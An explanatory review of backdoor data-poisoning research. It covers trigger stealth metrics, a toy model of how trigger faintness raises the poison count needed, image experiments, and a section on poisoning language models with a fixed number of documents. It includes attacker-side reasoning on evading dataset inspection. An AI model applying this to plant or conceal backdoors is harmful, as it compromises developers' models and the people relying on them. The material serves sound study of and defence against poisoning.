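# Trigger stealthiness and ease of learning in backdoor attacks

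## Backdoor poisoning and what makes a trigger stealthy

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally on ordinary inputs but produce an output the attacker has chosen whenever an input contains a particular mark or alteration, called the trigger. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a small share of the training examples and the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training. Developers often get their training data from third parties, so the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers.

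Someone may inspect the data before training starts, so attackers have a reason to make triggers hard to see. But faint triggers are often harder for the model to learn too. Most of the evidence on this conflict comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the definitions below are for that setting.

### Seventy-five images out of fifty thousand

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeats BadNets, the attack Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2017, on CIFAR-10. This standard dataset has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, split equally among ten classes such as birds, dogs and trucks. The attacker picks a target class, say "bird", adds a 3-by-3 black-and-white pattern to a corner of a few random images, and labels them all "bird". Seventy-five such images were enough for an effective backdoor.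 The trained model still distinguishes birds from trucks, but it classifies a truck as a bird when the pattern is in the corner of the image.

The *trigger* is the pattern or change that makes the backdoored model give the attacker's output. In general it is a function that takes an image and returns an altered one. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, give a formula for the common case, which with a slightly simplified notation reads

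x′ = M ⊙ [(1 − α)x + αp] + (1 − M) ⊙ x

where x is the clean image, M marks with a 1 every pixel that the trigger covers, p is the pattern, α is its opacity and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. An opacity of 1 in one corner gives the BadNets patch; a low opacity over the whole picture gives a ghostly overlay, as in the attack known as Blend. The *trigger amplitude* is how far the trigger moves pixel values, which for a blended trigger is the opacity. Turner and colleagues faded their corner pattern by adding a fixed amount, for instance 16 out of 255 brightness levels, where the pattern is white and subtracting it where the pattern is black. Some triggers do not fit the formula at all. WaNet, for example, bends the image slightly and has no fixed pattern.

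The *poison rate* is the share of the whole training set that the attacker has altered, here 75 out of 50,000, or 0.15%. Papers do not always count this way. Turner and colleagues mostly give percentages of a single class, so the same 75 images appear as 1.5%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, poison "10%" in every attack, but this means 10% of every class for most attacks and 10% of only the target class for one. On CIFAR-10, these are 5,000 and 500 images respectively.

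The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so if the target is "bird", the ASR is measured on 9,000 images, and an ASR of 90% means that the model classified 8,100 of them as birds. Images of real birds are excluded because even a model with no backdoor would classify most of them as birds, and counting them would raise the ASR by up to ten percentage points.

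*Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attacker has to keep it roughly intact because a developer would notice a drop. Low poison rates seldom reduce it noticeably. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% clean accuracy for ResNet18, a common convolutional network, both when trained on clean CIFAR-10 and when trained on a version with 0.3% BadNets images.

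### Why a network learns the trigger

Training pushes a network toward any cue that predicts the labels, whether or not the cue has anything to do with the task. In the poisoned set, the corner pattern is an unusually good cue because every image that carries it is labelled "bird", while the rest of the picture (a truck, a dog) points to some other answer. A cue that is easy to learn but irrelevant to the task is called a shortcut feature. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports experiments in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and the networks tended to settle on the simpler ones, such as colour before orientation. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in which a learner takes up a more complex feature only when the gain in predicting the data exceeds the added complexity of describing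 the feature. Their theory is about shortcuts in general, but it applies fairly readily to backdoors, since a fixed corner pattern is simple to describe and predicts the label of every poisoned image. More direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, in which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a shallow two-layer branch to a deeper network and trained the two together on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Under all five attacks they tried, the shallow branch had the higher ASR and the lower clean accuracy early in training, so the simpler part of the network learned the backdoor first. Turner and colleagues also measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, on their poisoned images. With the trigger, the loss was as low as on clean images or lower. Without it, the loss stayed high to the end of training, so the network was classifying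 those images by the trigger and had learned little else about them.

### Four things that go by the name of stealth

A paper may call an attack stealthy for any of four reasons. The first is that people cannot see the trigger. The second is that the labels look right, since a truck labelled "bird" looks suspicious to anyone inspecting the data even if the trigger is invisible. The third is that there are few poisoned images. A reviewer who draws 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random will see on average 0.75 poisoned images if the attacker planted 75, and 25 if the attacker planted 2,500. The fourth is that triggered images leave no trace in the trained model's internal representations, the lists of numbers the network computes from an image before it picks a class. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides this last sense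 into traces in the representations and traces in the model's weights.

An attack can have one of these properties and lack the others. Tajalli and colleagues ranked 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate by many measures of how conspicuous each was. The measures of change to the image mostly gave similar rankings (an average rank correlation of 0.69 within a dataset), but they correlated at −0.09 with measures of separation in the representations and at −0.28 with measures on the weights. Showing that poisoned images look clean is therefore poor evidence that the trained model looks clean.

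A backdoor that the model fails to learn leaves no traces inside it, so a lack of traces is not always a sign of good concealment. BppAttack, whose trigger reduces the number of colour levels, had an ASR of only 1.02% on the Imagenette photographs at a poison rate of 0.3%. On one of the study's measures, the distance between the representations of clean and triggered images was 0.040 at that rate, compared with 1.34 at a rate of 5%, where the attack mostly worked.

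Making a trigger less visible to people tends to make it harder for a model to learn, so the attacker may have to poison more images. If a fainter trigger needs four times as many poisoned images, each one is harder to recognise, but a reviewer is more likely to come across one. Whether this helps the attacker depends on what the reviewer can notice. Labels are best held constant when measuring how many more poisoned images a fainter trigger needs, for reasons given below.

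### How to measure visibility

The usual measures compare a clean image with its triggered copy. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let n be the number of values in the image (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10).

- The *largest pixel change* (written L∞) is the biggest difference at any single value.
- The *L2 norm* is the square root of the sum of all the squared differences.
- *PSNR*, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), in decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference. Higher means closer to the original.
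- *SSIM*, the structural similarity index, is (2mm′ + c₁)(2k + c₂) / [(m² + m′² + c₁)(s² + s′² + c₂)]. Here m and m′ are the mean brightness of the two images, s² and s′² their variances, k their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1.
- *LPIPS* passes both images through a network trained earlier on some other task and takes the distance between the features it extracts. Lower means closer.
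- The *fooling rate* comes from tests with people, and is how often they fail to pick out the poisoned image.

The choice between PSNR and SSIM depends partly on what counts as a difference between images. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes PSNR as a measure of raw pixel error and SSIM as closer to human sight because it accounts for brightness, contrast and structure. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) prefers LPIPS because two images can be very close pixel by pixel and still look different to a person.

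For a fixed image size, PSNR gives no information beyond the L2 norm, because MSE is the squared L2 norm divided by n. A 3-by-3 patch that moves each of its 27 values by 0.8 has an L2 norm of √(27 × 0.64), or about 4.16. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.075, about 19 levels out of 255, gives the same L2 norm and the same PSNR of 22.5 decibels. The patch is a hard-edged square in the corner, whereas the change to the whole image, if it raises every value, slightly brightens the photograph, and a person without the original would have little reason to suspect it.

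Real triggers behave similarly. Tajalli and colleagues measured the BadNets patch and the WaNet warp on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes, and the two come out almost level on L2:

| Measure | BadNets patch | WaNet warp |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| L2 norm | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| PSNR (decibels) | 26.53 | 26.58 |
| SSIM | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| LPIPS | 0.0415 | 0.0403 |

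The patch is plainly visible in the corner, while Xu and colleagues describe the warp as invisible to human inspection. Only the largest pixel change clearly rates the warp as stealthier. LPIPS rates the two nearly equal, and SSIM rates the patch as stealthier, presumably because a small square leaves the structure of most of the picture unchanged. A paper that reports only SSIM could therefore present the visible trigger as the stealthier one. The largest pixel change has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how much of the picture has changed.

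L2 norms are hard to compare across datasets because the norm sums over all pixel values and so grows with image size. The same blended trigger has an L2 norm of 4.92 on CIFAR-10 and 9.95 on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels, though its largest change (0.19 and 0.20) and PSNR (21.0 and 20.9) are nearly the same. The norm also depends on the pixel scale. Turner and colleagues' L2 bound of 300 is for pixel values from 0 to 255, and equals 1.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. Some attacks also use different triggers in training and at test time. Adap-Blend uses a weaker trigger in training, so its L2 norm on CIFAR-10 is 2.63 for the training images and 4.97 for the test images. The training figure is the relevant one for dataset inspection, because an inspector sees the weaker trigger.

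The fooling rate is the only measure in the list based on people's judgments, and it has to be compared with the chance level. If one image in the test is poisoned, a person who guesses will miss it 50% of the time when shown two images and 75% of the time when shown four. A fooling rate of 50% therefore indicates complete concealment with two images but fairly poor concealment with four.

### How to measure ease of learning

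Two quantities can measure how easy a trigger is to learn. One is the lowest poison rate at which the ASR reaches a given level, say 90%, with the training schedule fixed. The other is the number of epochs, or full passes over the training data, that the model needs to reach that level with the poison rate fixed. A smaller value of either means the trigger is easier to learn.

Both quantities control how many times the network is trained on the trigger. Turner and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 50 images in each, or 100 epochs of 1,000 steps. With 75 poisoned images in the training set, one appears about every 13 steps. Adding poisoned images makes them appear more often, while training longer adds steps at the same frequency. The two are not quite equivalent, because extra epochs repeat the same 75 images and extra poisoned images show the trigger on new ones. Also, in a data-poisoning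 attack, the developer decides how long to train.

Attack success rate (ASR) at a single high poison rate is a poor measure of either a trigger's stealthiness or how easily a network learns it. In the experiments of Tajalli and colleagues on Imagenette, BadNets reached 86.7% ASR and Blend 73.5% at a 0.3% poison rate. Raising the rate to 5% hid most of this difference, with BadNets at 100% and Blend at 98.9%.

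Training loss on the poisoned images can be used to measure learning speed without a triggered test set. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this loss usually falls faster than the loss on clean images, and faster still with a higher poison rate or a stronger trigger. In some BadNets runs, however, the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones, although the ASR was high. They suspect that random cropping during training had cut the small corner patch out of some images. ASR on test images avoids this problem, which is a reason to prefer it.

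Both quantities depend on the network as well as the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, BppAttack reached an ASR of 99.8% with ResNet18, 59.5% with VGG16 (another convolutional network) and 3.5% with a small vision transformer, which has a different design. A poison rate that is enough for one network may therefore fail on another.

### What the attacker controls

In a *data-only attack*, the attacker can alter the training examples but not the network or how the developer trains it. In a *training-control attack*, the attacker also runs or changes the training procedure and delivers the finished model. This attacker is much stronger, because they can adjust the trigger and the model's weights together, or add a loss term that hides the backdoor's traces. A network may never learn an invisible trigger from poisoned data alone, even if that trigger works under training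 control.

Papers classify WaNet differently. Wu and colleagues call it a training-control attack, while Zhu and colleagues list it with attacks whose poisoned images exist before training begins. The method itself may explain part of the confusion. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) describes it as training in three modes: 10% of the images get the warp as poison, another 20% get the warp plus noise and keep their correct labels, and the rest stay clean. A reported WaNet result can come from a run in which the attacker imposed this schedule or one in which the attacker only supplied images, and the reader has to find out which.

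Attacks also differ in how the poisoned examples are labelled. In a *dirty-label attack*, the label does not match what the example shows, as with the trucks marked "bird". In a *clean-label attack*, the label looks correct to a person, which can make the trigger much harder to learn. When Turner and colleagues put the corner pattern only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack nearly always failed. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, 2.5% of the training set, only one of the ten classes passed an ASR of 50%. The network could classify these images by their content, so it did not need to rely on the pattern. They then altered the images slightly to make the content harder to classify while the label still looked right, and 75 images were enough to pass 50% on half the classes.

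A faint trigger in a dirty-label attack may well need fewer poisoned images than a bold one in a clean-label attack, but that comparison would not show whether faintness made the difference. Comparing two attacks that differ in who controls the training has the same problem. In 2020, Pang and colleagues complained that papers tested rival attacks with different trigger shapes, sizes and transparencies, on different datasets and networks. Three years later, Abad and colleagues listed the settings reported in the original papers, with poison rates ranging from 0.5% to 50%.

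## Why a fainter trigger needs more poisoned data or longer training

The effect of faintness is easiest to see when an experimenter fades a single trigger and keeps the labels, network and training schedule fixed. In a toy model of this case, halving the trigger's amplitude requires four times as many poisoned images or four times as many training steps. Experiments support the direction of the effect but not the exact factor, and the evidence is much more limited for training steps than for poisoned images.

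### A toy model of the cost

For example, a linear classifier might decide whether an image shows a bird by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results to get a score s. It gives the image a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) of being a bird, so a positive score means "bird". The trigger adds a fixed pattern to the image, with an amplitude a measured by its L2 norm. If ordinary images contain nothing resembling the pattern, only poisoned images can change v, the classifier's weight on the pattern, and a triggered image gets a·v added to its score.

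The attacker puts the trigger on a share p of the training set, using pictures of trucks and dogs, and labels them "bird". Training starts with v = 0 and proceeds by gradient descent, which at every step moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the average error. If the step size, or learning rate, is η, one step changes the trigger weight by

Δv = η · r · p · a

where r is the probability that the classifier still gives to "not a bird" on the poisoned images. It is 0.5 at the start and rises toward 1 as the classifier learns what trucks and dogs look like. While r stays roughly constant, t steps give

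v ≈ η · r · p · a · t

effect of the trigger on the score = a · v ≈ η · r · p · a² · t

The amplitude a is squared because it has an effect both in training and at test time. A stronger trigger produces a larger gradient in training, so its weight grows faster, and at test time that weight multiplies a larger input. If the attacker uses different amplitudes in training and at test time, a² becomes the product of the two, which is why some attackers raise the amplitude only at test time (covered in a later section).

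Let m be the amount by which the content of a truck picture pulls the score below zero. The backdoor works on that picture once the trigger's effect exceeds m, which requires

p · t > m / (η · r · a²)

With the illustrative values η = 0.1, r = 1, m = 5 and a = 1, the product p·t has to reach 50, which takes about 33,000 steps at a poison rate of 0.15% (75 of 50,000 images). At half the amplitude, p·t has to reach 200, so the attacker needs either about 133,000 steps at the same poison rate or 300 poisoned images with the same number of steps.

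### Where the toy model fails

The derivation holds r constant, but once the classifier labels the poisoned images "bird" with some confidence, r shrinks toward zero and the gradient shrinks with it. From then on, the score of the poisoned images grows only with the logarithm of p·a²·t, so doubling the number of steps adds about 0.7 to it. A trigger strong enough to reach this stage early gains little from more amplitude. Wu and colleagues measured something similar in real networks, where the gradients from poisoned images were smaller in runs with more poison or a stronger trigger. They attribute this to the model learning those images more easily.

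In a clean-label attack, r can also fall because the classifier can fit the poisoned images by their content. Suppose a natural feature of birds, such as feathers, has amplitude b and occurs in a share q of the training set. Its effect on the score grows as q·b²·t and the trigger's grows as p·a²·t, until the classifier fits the labels and both stop growing. The trigger's effect is therefore p·a²/(q·b²) times that of the natural feature, regardless of the number of steps. If the attacker has altered 75 of the 5,000 bird images, p/q is 1.5%, and the trigger needs about eight times the amplitude of the natural feature to have the same effect.

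The distortions Turner and colleagues applied to their poisoned images weaken the natural feature, which keeps r high. Larger distortions raised the ASR but also made the labels less plausible. Adding a little plain random noise instead usually strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Their explanation is that a very noisy image has no content for the trigger to overcome, so the network can fit the label with an association between trigger and class that is too weak to override the clear content of a test image.

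The optimiser also affects how much poison or training a fainter trigger needs. The widely used Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. If only poisoned images act on v and few training batches contain one, the amplitude cancels out of the step, and the trigger's effect on the score grows as √p·a·t. Halving the amplitude then requires either twice as many steps or still four times as much poison. In a real network, ordinary images also act on the same weights, and if their gradients dominate the divisor, the effect again grows as p·a²·t.

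Most training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the toy model, decay of strength λ stops v from growing past r·p·a/λ. Turner and colleagues used a decay of 0.0002, a momentum of 0.9 (which carries over part of each step into the next) and an initial learning rate of 0.1. With those values, v in the toy model gets most of the way to its limit in roughly 5,000 of their 100,000 steps. After that, longer training adds little, and increasing v further takes more poisoned data or a higher-amplitude trigger.

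| Situation in the toy model | The trigger's effect on the score scales as | Cost of halving the amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, plain gradient descent | p·a²·t | 4 times the poison or 4 times the steps |
| Adam, with only poisoned images acting on the trigger weight | √p·a·t | 4 times the poison or 2 times the steps |
| Weight decay has stopped the growth | p·a² | 4 times the poison; more steps do not help |
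| Natural features fit the label first | p·a² | 4 times the poison; more steps do not help |
| Poisoned images already fitted | log(p·a²·t) | Very little |

The fourfold increase in poisoned data holds in every row except the last, while the effect on training steps varies from row to row. So even in the toy model, it is safer to claim that a fainter trigger needs more poisoned data than that it needs longer training.

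### BadNets and Blend

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg designed BadNets for an attacker who trains the model, so, as Turner and colleagues note, they did not study closely how many poisoned examples the attack needs. Low-opacity triggers date back to *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, also from 2017, by Chen, Liu and colleagues. They studied backdoors planted by an attacker who controls only the data, and tried less visible triggers, including the overlay now known as Blend or Blended. Later papers usually implement this overlay by mixing a cartoon picture, often Hello Kitty, into the whole photograph at low opacity.

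Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WPDA*, compared the two attacks at very low poison rates. They used a small convolutional network, PreAct-ResNet18, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The ASR was as follows:

| Poisoned images | Poison rate | BadNets patch | Blend overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 0.7% | 26.1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 56.1% |
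| 500 | 1% | 74.7% | 94.9% |

For Blend, doubling the number of images from 25 to 50 more than doubled the ASR, and a further tenfold increase added 39 percentage points. The toy model is consistent with this curve because test images differ in their margin m. The trigger flips the easy images first, so fewer remain to flip as the ASR approaches 100%.

The BadNets column is harder to reconcile with Turner and colleagues' finding that the same attack was very effective with about 75 images. Data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, may explain the gap. When Turner and colleagues added it to their clean-label attack, a trigger in one corner became essentially ineffective, but copies in all four corners worked better than without augmentation. They suggest that augmentation encourages the network to rely on the trigger by making the whole task harder. An overlay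 on the whole picture also survives cropping. If Song and colleagues used the usual augmentation, cropping and flipping would have removed their patch from some of the poisoned images or moved it within them.

The two columns therefore do not measure how much more poisoned data or training a fainter trigger needs. A patch and an overlay can have nearly the same L2 norm, and they differ in shape, position and resistance to cropping. The order can also reverse, since Tajalli and colleagues found that BadNets had the higher ASR on Imagenette at a poison rate of 0.3%. To isolate the effect of amplitude, an experimenter has to use a single pattern and vary only its amplitude.

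### Fading one trigger

Turner and colleagues (2019) varied both the amplitude of their corner pattern and the number of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, with "dog" as the target class. The attack was clean-label, with the poisoned images distorted as described above. They tested amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255 brightness levels and poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 of the dog images. The fainter triggers failed with 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set) but worked with 300 (0.6%) or more. With 300 images, each doubling of the amplitude from 16 to 64 raised the ASR by a similar amount, and the ASR stayed roughly constant from 64 to 255.

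As the toy model predicts, the curve rises and then plateaus once the network has fitted the trigger. But the toy model overestimates how many more images a fainter trigger needs. Between amplitudes 64 and 16, the squared amplitude falls by a factor of 16, so the toy model implies 16 times as many images for the same ASR. In the experiment, the faintest trigger already worked to some extent with 300 images, while the strongest of the faded triggers still failed with 75.

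Comparing with the full-strength pattern is less straightforward because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. A nominal amplitude of 255 changes a mid-grey pixel by only about 128, which is eight times the change at amplitude 16. By the toy model, the fainter trigger then needs 64 times as many poisoned images, or 4,800 for every 75, far more than the attack needed to start working. A deep network can learn filters that amplify a faint but regular pattern, which may be one reason the attack needed fewer images.

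Turner and colleagues ran the sweep for only one target class. They also increased the number of images by a factor of about four at each step, which is the toy model's factor for one halving of the amplitude, so estimating the exponent would require a finer grid. Although the attack worked at 300 images, the amplitudes may not all have reached the same ASR there, and the faintest trigger could need well over 300 images to match the others.

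Wu and colleagues later varied the amplitude of the same attack in *BackdoorBench*, on a scale from 0.1 to 1. The ASR fell significantly at amplitudes below 0.2. If 1 stands for the full 255 levels, 0.2 is 51 levels, close to where the plateau began in the 2019 experiments. The ASR depended in the same way on the size of the BadNets patch, the opacity of Blend and the number of colour levels in BppAttack.

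Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) tested much lower amplitudes in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They ran a dirty-label BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a square patch in the lower right corner with pixel values of 1, 3, 10, 15 and 30 out of 255. The model assigned a larger share of triggered images to the target as the pixel value rose. Because the poisoned images had wrong labels, their natural content could not explain those labels, which makes this experiment a closer match to the toy model than the 2019 sweep. It varied only amplitude, so it does not show how many extra poisoned images would have made up for a faint patch. The experiment tested the paper's theorem that a larger trigger makes an attack more successful, and a later section covers the rest of the theory.

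The same paper reports a simulation similar to the toy model. The simulation drew 100 points from two overlapping clouds in the plane, shifted a fifth of them by a fixed trigger and relabelled those. The learner was a kernel smoother, which classifies a point by a weighted average of the labels near it. Its error on triggered points fell as the trigger's length increased from 1 to 3 to 5, so the benefit of amplitude is not limited to neural networks.

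*TrojanZoo* (Pang et al., 2020) tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 using a 3-by-3 patch at different opacities. The ASR of most attacks dropped sharply when opacity fell below 40% (the paper plots transparency, which is 1 minus opacity). One attack, which places the patch at random positions during training, had an ASR near 10% at opacities of 20% or less, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

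The attacker in these experiments trains the model, so the results are weaker evidence about data-only attacks. Pang and colleagues also limited the number of optimisation steps so that clean accuracy fell by no more than 3 percentage points. Each point on the curve is the best result within that limit, so the attacker could not keep training until the model learned a faint trigger. The next table gives the ASR of BadNets and of an attack that optimises the trigger pattern and the model together. The ImageNet images are larger photographs, 224 by 224 pixels, from ten classes.

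| Dataset | Patch | Opacity | BadNets | Joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 | 100% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 | 20% | 72.4% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 × 3 | 20% | 64.5% | 98.8% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 3 × 3 | 100% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 7 × 7 | 20% | 11.4% | 96.6% |

Fading a patch to 20% opacity cuts its squared amplitude by a factor of 25. On CIFAR-10, this lowered BadNets' attack success rate by about 22 percentage points. On ImageNet, the faded patch failed even though it was larger than the solid one. Its squared amplitude, summed over all its pixels, was less than a quarter of the solid patch's, and it covered about 0.1% of the image, compared with almost 0.9% for the 3-by-3 patch on CIFAR-10. Joint optimisation recovered nearly all of the lost success, but it requires control of training and a free choice of pattern.

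Pang and colleagues also enlarged the patch from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels at a fixed opacity of 20%, which raised the ASR of most attacks by less than ten percentage points. In the toy model, this should help as much as raising the opacity from 20% to 50%, because both changes multiply the squared amplitude by about six. In their results, opacity mattered far more than size. Amplitude alone therefore doesn't fully predict ASR, probably because a convolutional network detects small local patterns and gains little from extra pixels once it can recognise one.

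### A subtle patch in a driving game

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, studied the question in networks that choose actions instead of classifying photographs. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to imitate an expert by predicting the expert's action from what the expert saw. Their expert was a trained program playing a car-racing game with frames of 96 by 96 pixels and five possible actions. In their clean-label attack, they put a 3-by-3 patch in the corner of some frames in which the expert had pressed "gas" and left the recorded action unchanged.

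The plain trigger was a bright red square. The subtler one was a square of random noise around mid-grey, drawn once and reused on every poisoned frame because a patch that changed from frame to frame would have been much harder to learn. The attack altered 5% of the "gas" frames, or 2.31% of the training set. The policy chose "gas" on 96.5% of triggered frames with the red patch and 80.4% with the noise patch, against 30.8% for a policy without a patch. Unlike the ASR, these rates include frames where "gas" was the right choice anyway. A second set of runs gave 97.9% for the red patch, 85.1% for the noise patch, and 88.1% for a third trigger that brightens the corner by 40 levels.

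The noise and brightening patches came close to full control when 20 to 25% of the "gas" frames carried them, or roughly 9 to 12% of the training set. Kalra and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between stealth and performance exists but is smaller than they expected. It does not look so small in poisoned frames, since the subtle patches needed at least four times as many as the red one. The true ratio may be higher, because the red patch was already near its ceiling at 5%, the lowest rate they report.

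This is weaker evidence about amplitude than a sweep of one trigger's amplitude, because red and noise patches differ in colour and texture as well as contrast. Nobody tested whether people find the noise patch harder to spot, either. The experiment does show that a clean-label attack can work without distorting the images, an approach that failed on CIFAR-10. A driving frame often allows more than one reasonable action, so the scene does not fully determine the label and r stays above zero. Kalra and colleagues similarly suggest that some patches slightly improved driving because the patch determines the action when the policy is uncertain.

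The attacker's control again levelled off as the patch grew, at about 5 by 5 pixels with 5% of the "gas" frames poisoned and between 5 and 10 pixels across with 20%.

### Can longer training make up for a faint trigger?

The sweeps above compare finished models, so they show that a faint trigger has a lower ASR at the end of a fixed schedule, but not whether it would catch up with more epochs. A direct test would train one network on a strong and a weak version of the same trigger and record the ASR of each after every epoch.

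The closest evidence is Wu and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that the training loss on poisoned images falls faster when the trigger is stronger. This supports the claim that a fainter trigger is slower to learn. It does not show that with enough extra epochs the network learns a fainter trigger as well as a stronger one, because a large network can bring the loss on poisoned images to zero by memorising each mislabelled image without learning the trigger.

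The toy model can include memorisation by giving each image a private detail, shared with no other image, with an L2 norm of c. If k of the N training images carry the trigger, then over t training steps the effect of an image's private detail on its own score grows as c²·t/N, and the effect of the trigger grows as k·a²·t/N. The ratio of the trigger's effect to the detail's is k·a²/c², which does not depend on t. With 75 poisoned images, the trigger has the larger effect only if its amplitude a exceeds about c/8.7. Below that, the classifier fits the poisoned images mainly by memorising them, and more epochs strengthen memorisation and the trigger association in the same proportion. Halving the amplitude requires four times as many poisoned images to keep the trigger's share the same.

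Turner and colleagues measured a high loss on their poisoned images without the trigger, which suggests that their network had not simply memorized those images. They report this for 300 poisoned images per class but not separately for each trigger amplitude, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of a very faint trigger.

The training schedule also limits the value of extra epochs. Turner and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 40,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 20,000 and 0.001 for the last 40,000. If growth in the trigger weight is proportional to the learning rate, 94% of it happens in the first 40,000 steps, and doubling the length of the last stage would add less than 1% to the total. Extra training would have to come in the first stage to have much effect, and in a data-only attack the developer sets the schedule.

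Longer training can therefore plausibly make up for a trigger's low amplitude only in the early phase, before memorisation, weight decay or a falling learning rate dominates. The experiments are consistent with models learning faint triggers later, but they do not establish that longer training overcomes this delay.

### Rate or count?

If a fainter trigger needs more poisoned data, the attacker may need to poison either a larger share of the dataset or just a larger number of examples. These requirements are equivalent when the dataset's size is fixed, but they differ when the developer adds clean data, because the same number of poisoned examples then makes up a smaller share.

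The toy model mostly favours the count. With k poisoned examples among N, batches of B examples and E epochs, the poison rate is k/N and the number of steps is N·E/B, so

p · t = (k/N) · (N·E/B) = k·E/B

and N drops out. A larger dataset dilutes the poison but also lengthens each epoch, and the model still sees every poisoned example E times. The comparison with memorisation also depends on k and not on N. Weight decay is the exception. Once it has stopped the growth of the trigger weight, the limit depends on p, because the trigger has to be refreshed often enough to offset the shrinking. Wang and colleagues left the matter open in 2023. They conjectured that success at a vanishing poison rate depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

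The best evidence that a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, comes from language models. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch with poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The trigger made the model produce gibberish, which they describe as a denial-of-service attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it worked about equally well at every model size. Larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

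The backdoor also became effective at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, most consistently with 500 documents. If the poisoned documents are spread evenly through the text, a model that is a third of the way through training has seen a third of them, however much clean text surrounds them. Souly and colleagues conclude that a backdoor becomes effective once a model has seen a fixed number of poisoned samples. The result also suggests that models forget little between poisoned documents, since larger models see much more clean text in between.

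*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. It also notes that their main experiment does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour such as leaking data, because the backdoor only produced gibberish and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

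An earlier fine-tuning result seems to conflict with this. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) tested an attack on three sizes of LLaMA with the same dataset of emotion labels. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 100% ASR at a poison rate of 3%, while the 13-billion and 30-billion models needed at least 5% and 10% respectively for similar performance. The paper suggests that a larger model needs more data to memorise the backdoor. These poison rates exclude an equally large set of "negative" examples, which teach the model not to respond to an incomplete trigger, so the attacker altered more of the data than the rates indicate.

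This experiment does not show that rate matters more than count, however. The dataset stayed the same while the model grew, so a higher rate always meant more poisoned examples. The result is evidence that the necessary count can rise with model size, at least for a complicated trigger in fine-tuning, which conflicts with any claim that 250 is a universal number. Souly and colleagues varied model size and clean data together, and the count they needed hardly changed. The two studies differ in the trigger, the target output and the kind of training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

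Neither study made a trigger fainter, and text has no direct equivalent of opacity. None of the image sweeps above added clean data while holding the number of poisoned images fixed. The claim that a fainter image trigger raises the required number of poisoned images, and not the required share, is therefore a reasonable guess based on a text result and a toy model of images, not a measurement.

If the guess is right, large datasets help an attacker who uses a faint trigger. Suppose fading a trigger raises the number of poisoned images needed from 75 to 300. A reviewer who draws 500 images at random from a set of 50,000 will then draw three poisoned ones on average. If the developer enlarges the set to 500,000 and the attacker still needs only 300, that average falls to 0.3.

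## Warped and sample-specific triggers compared with visible patches

The experiments on fading all used a pattern that stays the same from one image to the next. Two attacks from 2021 use sample-specific triggers, which change the pixels differently in each image. WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran, slightly warps the whole image. ISSBA, by Li and colleagues, uses a neural network to hide a short message in each image; benchmarks usually list it as SSBA. The pixel changes depend on the image even though the attacker applies the same warp or message every time.

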